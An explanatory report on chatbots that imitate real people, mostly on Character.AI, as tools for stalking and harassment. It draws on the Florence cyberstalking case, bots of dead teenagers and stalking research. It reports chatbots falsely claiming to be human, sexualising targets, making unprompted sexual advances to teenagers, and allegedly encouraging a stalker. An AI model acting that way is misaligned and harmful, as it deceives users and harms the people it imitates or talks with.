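# Chatbots of real people as a tool for stalking and harassment

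## What is a persona bot, and how is one made of a real person?

A persona bot is a chatbot that speaks as a particular real person. That person may be a pop star, a politician or an English teacher, and may not know that the bot exists. The *maker* is the user who builds the bot, and the *target* is the person it imitates. Most makers mean no harm, but some have built bots to harass their targets, using software that writes most of the lines for them.

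### Character platforms and companion apps

People usually build persona bots on character platforms, which are websites or apps where users write chatbot personas that other users can talk to. The best known is Character.AI, which two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded in 2021. By 2025 it had more than 20 million users and 18 million characters, according to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026). Janitor.AI and SpicyChat work much the same way.

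A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. On Replika, one of the older ones, each user shapes a single bot and talks to it. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, contrast this with Character.AI, where one user can chat with any number of characters that other people made. Many companion apps now offer both. The difference matters to a target because a Replika companion modeled on an ex talks only to the user who made it, while a character on Character.AI can be open to millions of strangers.

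Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and kept the service running, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In December it named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million. A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the sale excludes under-18s' accounts and associated data. Persona bots built by adults would therefore keep running under the new owner.

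### How a language model plays a part

Every character on such a site runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. The platform makes the model play a character by placing a description of that character before the conversation. Each time a visitor sends a message, the model receives the description, the chat so far and the new message as one document, and generates a reply that would plausibly follow. No step in this process checks the reply against the facts.

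A character therefore tends to stay in role even when a visitor asks a sincere question. In *The Ticker Tape*, a post for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, the law scholar Andelka Phillips quotes a chat from November 2026 in which somebody asked an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI whether it was human. The reply included the words "I am quite human, I assure you." Nobody is likely to believe this of Wilde, who died in 1900, but a visitor chatting with a bot of a living schoolteacher has less reason to doubt such a claim.

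The maker does not have to train a model on the target or know anything about programming. Character.AI's guide for makers, the *character book*, describes a quick mode that lets a user build a character in less than a minute. The guide lists four influences on a character's replies: the text about the character, the visitor's description of themselves, the current conversation, and users' ratings of replies, which shift the character slowly over time. The maker directly controls only the text about the character. Two visitors to the same persona bot can therefore meet rather different versions of the target, and a visitor who wants a quarrel or a flirtation has a fair chance of getting one.

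Visitors can also choose a "chat style", which sets how the replies read. Character.AI added two in September 2026, described in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026). One of them, ShortSqueak, produces brief, casual replies that resemble text messages. Both styles and unlimited messaging are free to all users, so neither the maker of a persona bot nor its visitors need to spend any money.

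### What the maker fills in

The text that a maker writes about a character is the character definition. On Character.AI it is spread over five fields, the largest of which is itself called Definition. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, set out the fields and their limits:

| Field | Required? | Limit (characters) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | 20 | Appears in the chat and, on a public bot, to other users |
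| Greeting | Yes | 4,096 | Opens each new conversation |
| Tagline | No | 50 | Short line that helps users find the character |
| Description | No | 500 | A few sentences or a paragraph about the character |
| Definition | No | 32,000 | Backstory, and instructions on how to talk and act |

The Definition field holds around five thousand English words, enough for a detailed life history. The maker can also include sample dialogue there, which, as Techopedia explains, steers the bot towards a desired way of responding. The maker can then upload a picture, pick a voice from a menu and add up to five tags.

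The typical character on Character.AI seems to consist of a name, an opening line and perhaps a paragraph. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) crawled about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025 and found that 33% had a description and only 4% had a definition. The second figure may be too low, because Character.AI lets makers hide the definition from other users, and a crawler would probably have recorded a hidden one as missing. The study also did not look separately at makers with a grudge, who may write much more.

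### What the model adds

Kieserman and colleagues tested whether the text a maker enters in each field of a character's profile reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one character and wrote "I'm 21 years old" in one field of each, using the tagline, description, greeting and definition for ten copies apiece. They then asked each copy its age. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one declined to answer, so the model receives text from all four fields, including the fifty-character tagline.

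In another 50 copies, the researchers put different ages in different fields, and no field reliably overrode the others. The more ages they supplied, the more likely the character was to give an age that appeared in none of the fields. When asked how old it was, one character turned the conversation suggestive.

The model fills in whatever the maker leaves out. Suppose a maker gives a bot the target's first name, job and home town. A visitor who asks about the target's marriage, drinking or political views will get a fluent answer that the model has made up. For a celebrity, the model can draw on whatever its training text contained about that person. That text usually contains little or nothing about a private individual, so the model has only the maker's few lines and general patterns of how similar people talk to work from. The replies give true and invented details in the same tone, so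 a visitor cannot tell which are which, and the true details make the invented ones easier to believe.

Characters also do not reliably follow their instructions. Blake and colleagues collected complaints from teenage users about characters that walked even though their makers had put them in a wheelchair, and about characters playing family members that made unprompted romantic advances. Kieserman and colleagues found similar complaints from some Reddit users, and noticed makers adding disclaimers to their characters' greetings to warn that they did not fully control what the character might say. A persona bot can therefore produce sexual or cruel lines in the target's name that its maker never wrote. Users disagreed about whether to blame the platform, the maker or the person chatting for such lines.

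### Who can talk to the bot

Character.AI offers three visibility settings. A public bot, the default, appears in the site's search, and anyone can talk to it. An unlisted bot does not appear in search, but anyone with the link can talk to it. Only its maker can talk to a private bot.

Whether a bot is private, unlisted or public largely determines who can come to harm. Only the maker can see a private bot, so any danger to the target comes from what the maker goes on to do. An unlisted bot can circulate through a school class or workplace without appearing when the target searches for their own name. A public bot exposes the target to strangers, who may mistake its replies for the target's real opinions or go looking for the target. Because public is the default, makers who never think about the setting give their bots the widest audience.

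A public bot can have visitors without being famous. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.8 million characters in 2025, and the median character had exchanged 733 messages with all its users combined. That count includes the maker's own messages, and the median number of upvotes was only two, so many of these bots may have had few users. The collection also leaves out private bots, which outsiders cannot see.

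If a bot's maker hides its definition from visitors, a target who finds the bot cannot tell which of its statements the maker wrote and which the model generated. Bots may also outlast their makers' accounts. Kieserman and colleagues checked 50 public characters that were missing from their makers' pages and found 37 still online although the maker's page was no longer accessible.

### How a persona bot differs from other imitations

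A fake profile is an account in the target's name, often with the target's photographs, run by a person who writes the posts and messages. A persona bot replies by itself, at any hour and to any number of people at once. A voice clone is a synthetic copy of someone's voice that speaks whatever text its user supplies. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that software has generated or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. A deepfake is a finished file that the target can point to and ask a site to delete, whereas a persona bot writes something new for each visitor, and the target may never see most of it.

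In practice the forms overlap. A persona bot can carry the target's photograph as its icon, and Character.AI's AvatarFX feature makes characters speak, sing and move on video.

People also make chatbots of themselves, or agree to let someone else do it. In *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), researchers from National Taiwan University and the company CMoney built bots of social media influencers, with explicit consent from each influencer whose bot they evaluated. Their safeguards include having a person review a bot's text before it goes out and letting influencers switch the bot off or withdraw consent. The technique is close to what a hostile maker uses, but the influencers have a say over the result.

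Even if someone consents to a bot built from their message archive, the bot also draws on what other people wrote to them. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on such personal clones, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity, under which sending a message in a private conversation does not imply consent to its use in a different setting. The paper treats unauthorised AI impersonators as an even more pressing concern.

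### What most makers do with characters

Fan fiction accounts for a large share of what users build. Lee and Joseph linked roughly one character in four to a particular fandom, such as an anime series or a video game, using a method tuned to avoid false matches. Kieserman and colleagues had a language model label a much smaller sample using hand-checked rules, and it classified 57% of ordinary characters and 39% of the most popular ones as fan fiction. By either estimate, much of the site is people writing stories with characters they already love. Others use it for parody, comfort or writing practice.

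Blake and colleagues sorted the characters that young users described into seven types, three of which can involve a real person. An "Icon" copies or remixes a public figure or a media character, a "Mirror" is a version of the user, and a "Proxy" stands in for someone the user knows. Their examples include an English teacher, a crush and a boyfriend "as a joke". One boy's friend had made a bot of herself and wanted him to chat with it. These bots sound affectionate or silly, but there is no evidence that anyone except the girl who made her own had agreed to be copied. The users' messages date from before November 2025, when Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

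A Proxy made for fun can look identical on the creation page to one made out of spite. They differ in the maker's purpose and in what happens to the target afterwards.

### The vocabulary of harassment

Stalking is repeated unwanted conduct, aimed at one person, that causes fear or serious distress. A single nasty message is not stalking, but a long run of them may be. Cyberstalking is stalking done wholly or mainly by digital means. In stalking by proxy, the offender gets other people to contact or trouble the target, and those people may not know they are taking part. For example, an offender might make a public persona bot that encourages strangers to visit the target at work.

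Impersonation means posing as another person, or passing off words as theirs, in a way that others may believe. A persona bot is a borderline case because visitors to its site expect chatbots, but its replies may include claims that it is human. Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent. A maker who puts the target's real address in a public bot's greeting has doxed them, even if nobody chats with the bot.

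Tech abuse is the use of ordinary digital tools to control, monitor or torment someone, often a partner or former partner. Shared accounts, phone trackers and smart doorbells are familiar tools for it, and a persona bot that a former partner fills with private memories would be another.

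## What has happened in the known cases, and how common are they?

The best-documented stalker to use persona bots is James Florence Jr., an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts. He built at least three chatbots of a university professor, programmed so that they could give strangers her home address and invite them over. Most of the other known cases concern people who had died, several of them teenagers, and families, lawyers or journalists found chatbots of them on Character.AI. No one knows how many private people are impersonated by hostile bots, and the two large studies of Character.AI used methods that could not have measured this.

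### James Florence and the professor

Florence met the professor through a mutual friend and went to parties at her home between 2015 and 2017, according to Boston 25 News' *Plymouth man accused of using AI, social media to ‘sadistically’ cyberstalk woman*. In late 2017 he posted an advertisement in the casual-sex section of Craigslist, a classified-ads site. It showed a photograph of her underwear and looked as though she had written it. That detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), whose contents Florence admitted when he pleaded guilty, so most of this account is not in dispute.

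By February 2023 he had posted pictures of her, edited to make her look naked, on a website that shames women, along with her driving licence, phone number and home address. Strangers wrote to her and threatened to send the pictures to her colleagues or students unless she produced sexual images for them. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reported from the court records that Florence had allegedly posted 128 images a total of 687 times on one such forum in just over a year.

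Florence then made chatbots of the professor on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. 404 Media identified one platform as CrushOn.ai, which advertised uncensored sexual chat but banned pictures of real people, including people a user knows personally. Florence gave the bots the professor's date of birth, home address, job, education, hobbies and usual way of dressing. He also gave them the names and jobs of her husband and a close friend, and the date of her mother's death. A visitor who asked where she lived could receive her real address, followed by "Why don't you come over?"

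Florence had worked for ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, and held a "Secret" security clearance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*. He used his considerable technical skill to hide his identity, but for the bots he mainly needed to know a great deal about the professor.

The bots probably made her ordeal worse, but nobody has shown by how much. The investigator based the example about the address on subscriber records and a conversation with a chatbot administrator. Neither the statement of facts nor the sentencing announcement records how many strangers talked to the bots, or whether anyone went to the house. Boston 25 News reported that the professor had received at least 60 distressing texts, emails and calls from unknown senders. Prosecutors tied the threats over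 sexual images to the edited pictures, but some of the other messages may have come from people who had talked to a bot.

Prosecutors first charged Florence with stalking only the professor. FBI agents searched his home on 11 September 2024 and identified six more victims from his devices. They included a relative, a former co-worker, a former partner and the daughter of another victim, the Plymouth Independent reported. Two of the seven were under 18 when he started. In all, he used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, and he used at least 30 of those accounts to harass or impersonate the professor.

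Florence's campaign began in 2008, long before character platforms existed, and had run for about 15 years by other means before he added persona bots. For the other six women, the U.S. Department of Justice described hacked accounts, altered photographs and profiles in their names, but no chatbots. In one woman's profile he invented sexual tastes, gave her real address and invited strangers to contact her for sex. One of the women became nervous about going to the grocery store, in case somebody there thought they had talked to her online. Agents also found that the My AI assistant on Florence's Snapchat account looked strikingly like the professor, a use that involved no strangers.

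Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. On 23 July 2025 Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for 57 months, according to the Plymouth Independent. The sentence is weak evidence of how seriously a court would take a persona bot on its own, because it covers conduct against seven women over 16 years, and the possession count carried a maximum of 20 years, compared with five for each count of cyberstalking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women*.

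The U.S. Department of Justice reported that when Florence went to prison, many of his victims were still getting harassing and threatening messages from people who had found his posts. Some of the impostor accounts were still visible in February 2025, five months after his arrest, and Twitter had refused a request to take one of them down.

### Bots of people who had died

Jennifer Crecente was 18 and in her last year of high school in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father, Drew Crecente, founded a charity against teenage dating violence and set up a Google Alert for mentions of her. In October 2024 the alert led him to a Character.AI bot with her name and yearbook photograph. He did not know who had made it or when. Loh reported in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that a counter on the bot's profile showed at least 69 chats.

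The profile presented her as a friendly, knowledgeable character with expertise in journalism and video game news. That description fits her uncle Brian, who founded the gaming news site Kotaku, better than it fits a teenager who died in 2006. The maker, or software the maker relied on, seems to have mixed up the two. Nothing in the profile suggests malice, and the maker may not have known that she had been murdered.

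Drew Crecente used Character.AI's support form to ask for the bot's removal and received an automated reply with a case number. His brother Brian complained on X to almost 31,000 followers, and within an hour and a half the company replied on X that it had removed the bot. Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman* quoted a blog post in which Brian asked why grieving relatives have to find and report such things themselves.

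Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate chats with a Character.AI version of a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In March 2025, her lawyers searched the app and found bots of Setzer. Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* that there were at least four, each made by a different user whose account was listed as a minor's. Garcia's lawyers said the bots also offered voice calls in a clone of his voice.

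Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, quoted lines from the bots of Setzer, including "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend" and "help me". One maker called the bot a tribute, but its profile alluded to the lawsuit and turned Setzer's death into a game in which the visitor might free him from the site. His mother, Garcia, said that seeing the bots a month after the anniversary of his death traumatised her again. Character.AI deleted them after her lawyers and journalists complained.

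At least four users made chatbots of Setzer after his death, whereas the Florence conviction concerned one determined man. When a story is in the news, people with no connection to the family may build bots from what they have read.

In October 2024 *The Telegraph* found Character.AI bots of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Russell took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and two teenagers murdered Ghey, who was 16, in 2023. Character.AI said it deleted the bots after learning of them. The charity founded in Russell's memory called them "sickening", according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. Newsio's *'A gut punch'* (2024) reported that users had also made a bot of Ghey's mother, Esther. Esther Ghey is alive, so she is herself a target, but the news reports focused on the bots' existence and did not describe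 what they said to visitors.

In December 2024 Futurism's reporters found many bots on Character.AI of children killed in the school shootings at Sandy Hook, Columbine and Robb Elementary. Character.AI removed only some of the school-violence bots that the reporters pointed out, Harrison Dupré wrote. In 2026 Futurism found one account with 24 bots of real mass killers, and could find such characters with simple keyword searches.

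It is doubtful that any of these cases counts as stalking. For example, there is no sign that the maker of the Crecente bot meant her family to see it, though the relatives still suffered. The bots that mocked Setzer come closer to harassment, because his mother was in the news and at least one maker knew about her lawsuit.

### Teachers, classmates and former partners

Someone making a chatbot out of spite would most likely pick a teacher, a classmate, a former partner or perhaps a journalist who had written something unwelcome. Very few such cases have become public. The clearest example is the professor Florence targeted, whom he knew socially rather than as her student. The bots of a teacher and a crush that Blake and colleagues found seem to have been jokes or daydreams.

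Recent prosecutions for stalking with AI mostly involve tools other than chatbots of real people. In June 2026 a man appeared in federal court on charges of harassing a Georgia college student for months with fake accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images, according to WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026). Joshua Stilman of Michigan pleaded guilty to cyberstalking with AI-generated pornography, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced a sentencing date in May 2026. Neither case, as reported, involved a chatbot of the victim.

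A third defendant, Brett Michael Dadig, allegedly used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" while he harassed more than ten women. According to Landymore's *ChatGPT Encouraged a Violent Stalker, Court Documents Allege*, prosecutors allege that its replies encouraged him to continue. The chatbot was central to the case, but it served as his confidant and did not imitate any of the women. Counting all "AI stalking" prosecutions would therefore greatly overstate how many cases involve persona bots.

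### What the bots did

The known bots harmed people mainly by inviting strangers to contact or visit them, giving out their private information, sexualising them, or mocking them.

| Bot | Lure | Expose | Sexualise | Mock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence's professor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Sewell Setzer | No | No private facts reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Jennifer Crecente | No | No | No | No |
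| Molly Russell, Brianna Ghey, Esther Ghey | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Celebrities | No | No | Yes | No |

The last row refers to a test by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. User-made Character.AI bots of the actor Timothée Chalamet, the singer Chappell Roan and the American football player Patrick Mahomes talked about sex, self-harm and drugs with test users aged 13 to 15. According to Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens*, the groups sometimes pushed to see how a bot would react, but some bots made sexual advances unprompted. The concern was mainly for the teenagers, but the celebrities' names were also on sexual messages to children that they never wrote. Character.AI said it had removed the bots.

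Only Florence's bots combined several of these harms, and the combination made them dangerous. The sexual talk gave visitors a reason to want to meet the woman, and the address told them where to go. People sometimes act on such conversations. *He Travelled 2,000 km to Meet the Love of His Life* (Ginzburg, 2026) describes a 49-year-old building worker in Brazil who fell in love with a woman he had met on social media, sold his belongings and travelled 2,000 kilometres to meet her. When he arrived, he discovered that she was an AI-generated character. If somebody had modelled the character on a real woman and given out her address, he would have gone to her home.

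The Crecente bot fits none of the four columns. It revealed no secrets and made no jokes, but the use of Crecente's name and face without permission was enough to cause what her father described as fury, confusion and disgust.

### Why so few cases come to light

Each of these cases came to light because somebody had unusual means of finding the bot or publicizing it. Federal agents had Florence's devices and the platform's subscriber records. Setzer's family had lawyers, and a national newspaper searched for bots of Russell and Ghey. Drew Crecente had a Google Alert and a brother with a large following, and he told Loh that he was angry on behalf of people who had neither a platform nor a journalist in the family. A private person whose first name and photograph were used for a bot on an obscure site might never find out.

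On the other hand, reporters and prosecutors take up the worst cases, or those involving famous people or victims of tragedy, so the typical bot of a private person is probably much milder than Florence's. Four or five episodes are enough to show that ordinary users can build such bots and that strangers will talk to them, but not how common the bots are or whether the problem is growing.

Databases of AI incidents do not solve this, because they draw on the same news coverage. The database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has an entry for the celebrity bots, *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (2025). Software wrote the summary, which links the bots to at least one suicide. That suicide is probably Setzer's, but his last chat was with a fictional character. Counting such entries would mean counting press reports, some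 of them mixed up with each other.

### What the counts of Character.AI leave out

Lee and Joseph come closest to counting bots of real people. They analysed 2.1 million English-language greetings from their crawl of Character.AI and found 2.2 billion interactions with such bots, about a tenth of all interactions with characters they could link to a fandom. Members of K-pop bands accounted for 6.6% of the fandom-linked interactions, other celebrities (many of them YouTube influencers) for 2.4%, and athletes for 1.1%.

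The figure includes almost no private individuals because of how the researchers selected names. Software picked out the names of people and works of art in the greetings, and the researchers kept only those that occurred in more than 25 greetings. They then grouped names that tended to appear together, such as the members of one band. Language models assigned each name to a fandom or marked it as ambiguous, and one of the researchers checked the result. The count leaves out the ambiguous names.

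The 2.2 billion figure isn't evidence that users seldom copy people they know, because the study set out to measure fandoms and could miss such bots. Suppose that 100,000 users had each built a bot of a different former partner. If they had used full names, most of the names would appear in only one greeting, far below the threshold of 25, and the study would report almost none of them. If they had used only first names, "Emma" would easily pass the threshold, but a language model would have no fandom to put her in, so these bots would be missing too.

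Kieserman and colleagues collected more than twice as many characters, though still only about a third of those on the site, and did not count how many imitated real people. They started from Character.AI's own list of bots, which they noticed left out popular imitations of real people such as Elon Musk, and then added the public characters on each maker's page. This meant unlisted bots were included only if they were on the company's list, and just 2,889 were. An unlisted bot that pupils share by link is therefore very likely to be missing.

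Even with a complete list of characters, it would be hard to tell which ones depict real people. About 14% of the ordinary characters sampled had a school setting, typically with an invented classmate or teacher. A bot of a real girl in a real school, with a first name and a line about being a bully, would look the same as the fictional ones to anyone who didn't know her. The platform's complaint records would therefore be a better starting point than any crawl, although they would omit targets who never found their bot.

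Both studies also cover only Character.AI, and Florence used at least one other site. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that users banned from the big platforms are moving to small companion sites, many of them run by one developer, with weak age checks and light moderation. Someone who wants to make a sexual bot of an ex has an obvious reason to go there. Findings from Character.AI may therefore be a poor guide to the sites with the worst bots.

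### What surveys measure

Surveys avoid the bias of news reports because they ask a sample of the whole population the same questions. Madeleine Janickyj, Niels Blom and Leonie Tanczer analysed the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large national survey of people's experience of crime, and found that the share of people who had experienced cyberstalking rose from 1.0% in 2012 to 1.7% in 2020. A rate of 1.7% is several hundred thousand people. Offline stalking was still more common but grew more slowly, according to *Online and offline stalking victimisation in the Crime Survey*, a summary by VISION, the three researchers' British research group on violence.

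Persona bots can have contributed almost nothing to that rise, because Character.AI opened its test version to the public in October 2022, two years after the data end. The figures do show that there were already so many cyberstalkers before the tool arrived that a small fraction of them could produce thousands of hostile bots. This is a guess, since no one knows what fraction has tried.

The survey's questions would also need to change before it could measure such bots. One question asks about cards, letters and text messages together, so researchers cannot tell from the answer whether the stalker used the post or a phone. VISION recommends splitting it in two. That would make the cyberstalking figure more precise, but the survey would still have no question about persona bots. A respondent whose ex had made one would have to decide whether it counted as a message, an impersonation or nothing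 on the list.

Police records probably miss cases for a different reason. Younger respondents to the survey were more likely than older ones to have experienced stalking, yet they more often thought it was wrong but not a crime, and people who don't think something is a crime have little reason to report it. Young people are also the most likely to know somebody with a Character.AI account, since traffic estimates that Lee and Joseph cite put more than half of the site's users at 24 or younger.

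## What does stalking research say about the offenders and the effects on their targets?

Psychiatrists and criminologists had studied stalkers for nearly thirty years before it became easy to build a chatbot of a former partner. They learned a good deal about why people stalk and how it affects their targets, but mostly from cases involving phone calls, letters, following and, later, social media. *Cyberstalking Perpetrators and Their Methods* (Weekes, Storey and Pina, 2025) reviews 80 studies of online stalking and discusses technologies ranging from anonymous texting services to doorbell cameras, but not chatbots. Any account of the people who make hostile persona bots therefore has to be inferred from research on people who stalked by other means.

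### Five types of stalker

The standard classification of stalkers comes from *Study of Stalkers* (Mullen, Pathé, Purcell and colleagues, 1999), which described 145 people seen at a forensic psychiatry clinic in Melbourne between 1993 and 1997. Nearly all had been referred by courts, correction services, police or doctors. Each had made at least ten unwelcome attempts to approach or contact somebody over at least four weeks. Of the stalkers, 79% were men, and about half had never had a long-term relationship. The stalking had lasted from four weeks to 20 years, with a median of 12 months. Ex-partners made up 30% of the victims, and another 23% had dealt with the stalker professionally, usually as the stalker's doctor.

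The researchers sorted the stalkers into five types by motive and context.

| Type | Number of the 145 | What the stalker wants | What keeps the stalking going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 52 | To win back or punish someone who ended a relationship | A semblance of the old relationship, or satisfaction at causing distress |
| Intimacy-seeking | 49 | Love from someone seen as a true love | A fantasy relationship in an otherwise lonely life |
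| Incompetent | 22 | A date or a brief sexual encounter | Very little, so it usually stops soon |
| Resentful | 16 | To frighten someone over a real or imagined wrong | A sense of power and control |
| Predatory | 6 | To prepare a sexual attack | Pleasure in power, and rehearsing the attack in fantasy |

The last column draws mainly on *Management of stalkers* (2001), a treatment guide by three of the same researchers, Mullen, Pathé and Purcell.

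The types overlap, so placing a person in one of them takes judgement, and the researchers called the scheme tentative. Their sample also leans towards severe cases and mental illness. They thought several thousand people in the state of Victoria had probably been stalked during the study, but the courts convicted only 284 stalkers. Still, *Threats to public figures and association with approach* describes the scheme as the generally accepted standard, and the scheme is now part of the Stalking Risk Profile, which professionals use to judge how dangerous a stalker is. The version for public figures drops the rejected type and adds others, such as people seeking help or attention. Stalkers who use a bot of a pop star may therefore need different categories from those who use a bot of an ex.

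### What a persona bot might offer each type

No study seems to have matched these types to the people who make persona bots, so the pairings here are inferences from what sustains each type's stalking.

A rejected stalker who wants reconciliation could make a private bot of his former partner that apologises and takes him back as often as he likes. If he wants revenge, he could make a public one that humiliates her. He would also have better material for a bot than most stalkers, since he knows how she talks and may still have her messages. Rejected stalkers used a wider range of methods than most other types, so a bot would probably be one tool among several. In *You Want to Catch the Biggest Thing Going in the Ocean*, a study of men who had stalked their partners, the men seemed to believe that love would win if they persisted. A bot that agrees to reconcile after enough pleading would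 encourage that belief.

An intimacy seeker could use the bot as a complete substitute for the person. Mullen told Psychiatric News' *Stalker Classification Aids Diagnosis, Treatment* that most stalkers are "looking for some semblance of a relationship in a life devoid of intimacy". In their guide, Mullen, Pathé and Purcell suggest that a pet can sometimes meet part of an intimacy seeker's need for affection. A chatbot might do the same, so that the stalker leaves the real person alone. It could just as easily make things worse. Of the 49 intimacy seekers, 27 had erotomanic delusions, meaning they were convinced that the other person loved them, and a bot professing love in that person's name would seem to confirm the belief.

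An incompetent stalker would get less out of such a chatbot, because he wants to meet a real person, often one he hardly knows. He tends to give up quickly and move on to somebody else. But a bot that welcomes every clumsy advance could lead him to expect the same from the next woman he approaches.

Resentful stalkers seem the most likely to build a public, insulting bot. They often prefer threats they can deny responsibility for, such as putting a victim's name in a newspaper's death notices or sending undertakers to the house. With a chatbot, they can similarly blame the model for its worst lines. Their satisfaction depends on the target finding out, so they might well send her the link.

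A predatory stalker could use a private bot of his target to rehearse an attack. He would learn nothing new about her real movements, but the bot's invented replies might persuade him that she would welcome him. A public bot would suit him poorly, because predatory stalkers usually stay out of sight.

### Where Florence fits

James Florence does not fit neatly into any of the five types. One of his seven victims was a former partner, which suggests a rejected stalker, but others were not, including a relative. The rejected type also includes broken friendships and working relationships, which accounted for nine of the 52 cases in Melbourne. However, reports about Florence do not show that all seven women had ended a relationship with him.

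The humiliation of the victim fits the resentful type of stalker. Half of the resentful stalkers in the study had a general grievance and picked their victims at random, but the published accounts of the Florence case do not identify any grievance. The sexual material suggests the predatory type, most of whom had a paraphilia, a persistent and unusual sexual interest. However, each of the six predatory men in the study was preparing his own attack, and predatory stalkers are the least intrusive type, whereas Florence invited strangers to visit the victim.

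Florence may be best described as a mixture of the resentful and predatory types, who enjoyed sexual humiliation for its own sake. He probably also fits the types poorly partly because the Melbourne researchers counted someone as a stalker only if they approached or communicated with the victim. Much of what Florence did was communicate with other people about his victims. Someone who did only that, as the maker of a public persona bot might, could have been left out of the sample.

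### Getting other people to do it

Stalkers enlisted other people long before chatbots. Mullen and two colleagues coined the term "stalking by proxy" for this, and *Stalking by proxy* (2012), a chapter of their book first printed in 2000, describes the helpers as mostly unwitting. A delivery driver, for example, brings an order that looks genuine. Friends and relatives may believe the stalker is the real victim, and some helpers take bribes with little moral concern. In the Melbourne study, stalkers ordered pizzas in their victims' names, often for the early hours, and even ambulances. A stranger who turns up, perhaps for sex, because a persona bot invited him is deceived in much the same way as the pizza driver.

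Estimates of how often stalkers involve other people range from 2% to 40%, largely because they measure different things. In the clinic's sample, three of the 145 stalkers had persuaded acquaintances to help with the pursuit. Sheridan, Davies and Boon (2001), in *Course and Nature of Stalking*, surveyed 95 self-defined victims in Britain and Northern Ireland and found that stalkers did not always act alone. Bocij (2003), in *Victims of cyberstalking*, cites the same three researchers as finding that 40% of victims said the stalker's friends or family had joined in. Bocij thought this figure was too high and suspected an unusual sample or a loose definition.

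In Bocij's own survey, 24% of respondents said that someone had encouraged other users to harass, threaten or insult them. He sent a questionnaire to five people in his address book, who passed it on, and 169 people answered. The sample was not representative, and the figure covers all respondents, including those who did not meet his definition of a cyberstalking victim. It may also include cases in which nobody acted on the encouragement. Bocij found that 21.9% of respondents were victims of cyberstalking if every incident had to come from the same person, and 33.9% if there could be several offenders. A survey that assumes a single offender may therefore miss many people whom a group has harassed.

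The strangers who wrote to the professor probably did not know that Florence existed, but those who tried to blackmail the professor knew what they were doing. A bot's visitors could likewise range from people who sincerely believe they have been invited to people who enjoy joining in the harassment.

According to the same chapter, victims sometimes wrongly believe their stalker has recruited others, such as telephone engineers, car mechanics or council workers. The target of a persona bot who has not found the bot may tell a story that sounds equally unlikely, that strangers keep contacting her and insisting she asked them to. A doctor or police officer could easily mistake her true account for a delusion.

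### Is cyberstalking a new offence or an old one?

Researchers have argued for over twenty years about whether cyberstalking is a new kind of offence or offline stalking with new tools. Bocij argued that it is new. In his survey, 42% of victims did not know who was harassing them and only 9% named an ex-partner, whereas most offline stalkers know their victims. The harassment lasted eight months on average, shorter than the usual figures for offline stalking. In *An exploration of predatory behaviour in cyberspace*, McFarlane and Bocij (2003) built a separate classification of cyberstalkers from interviews with 24 victims.

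Neither survey finding is strong. Victims who cannot tell who is behind an anonymous account may still be dealing with an ex, as Bocij accepts for some of the cases. For 26% of the victims, the harassment was still going on when they answered, so the average duration would have been longer if he had followed them until it ended.

Nobles, Reyns and colleagues (2014), in *Protection Against Pursuit*, argued that every case of cyberstalking is also stalking, because stalking consists of repeated contacts that frighten, threaten or harass, whether or not they are sent by email. They then compared two groups from a 2006 US national survey: 1,237 stalking victims who had not been harassed online and 296 who had. They expected the groups to be similar, but found differences in how long the stalking lasted, how much it cost the victims and how afraid they were at the start. Victims who had been harassed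 online also took more steps to protect themselves. Many of the 296 had probably been stalked offline too, though, so the differences may reflect more intense stalking rather than anything specific to the internet.

The best evidence that cyberstalking resembles offline stalking is Sheridan and Grant's 2007 study of 1,051 self-defined stalking victims. Almost half (47.5%) reported harassment over the internet, but the researchers classified only 7.2% as victims of cyberstalking. Victims gave broadly similar accounts of how the stalking developed, how they responded and how it affected them and others, regardless of how much of it happened online. One difference was that offline stalking was more strongly associated with changes of job and routine, and cyberstalking with the loss of important relationships. *Modes of cyberstalking and cyberharassment* applied Sheridan and Grant's categories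 to 278 British victims, separating online-only cases from those that crossed between online and offline because the effects may differ.

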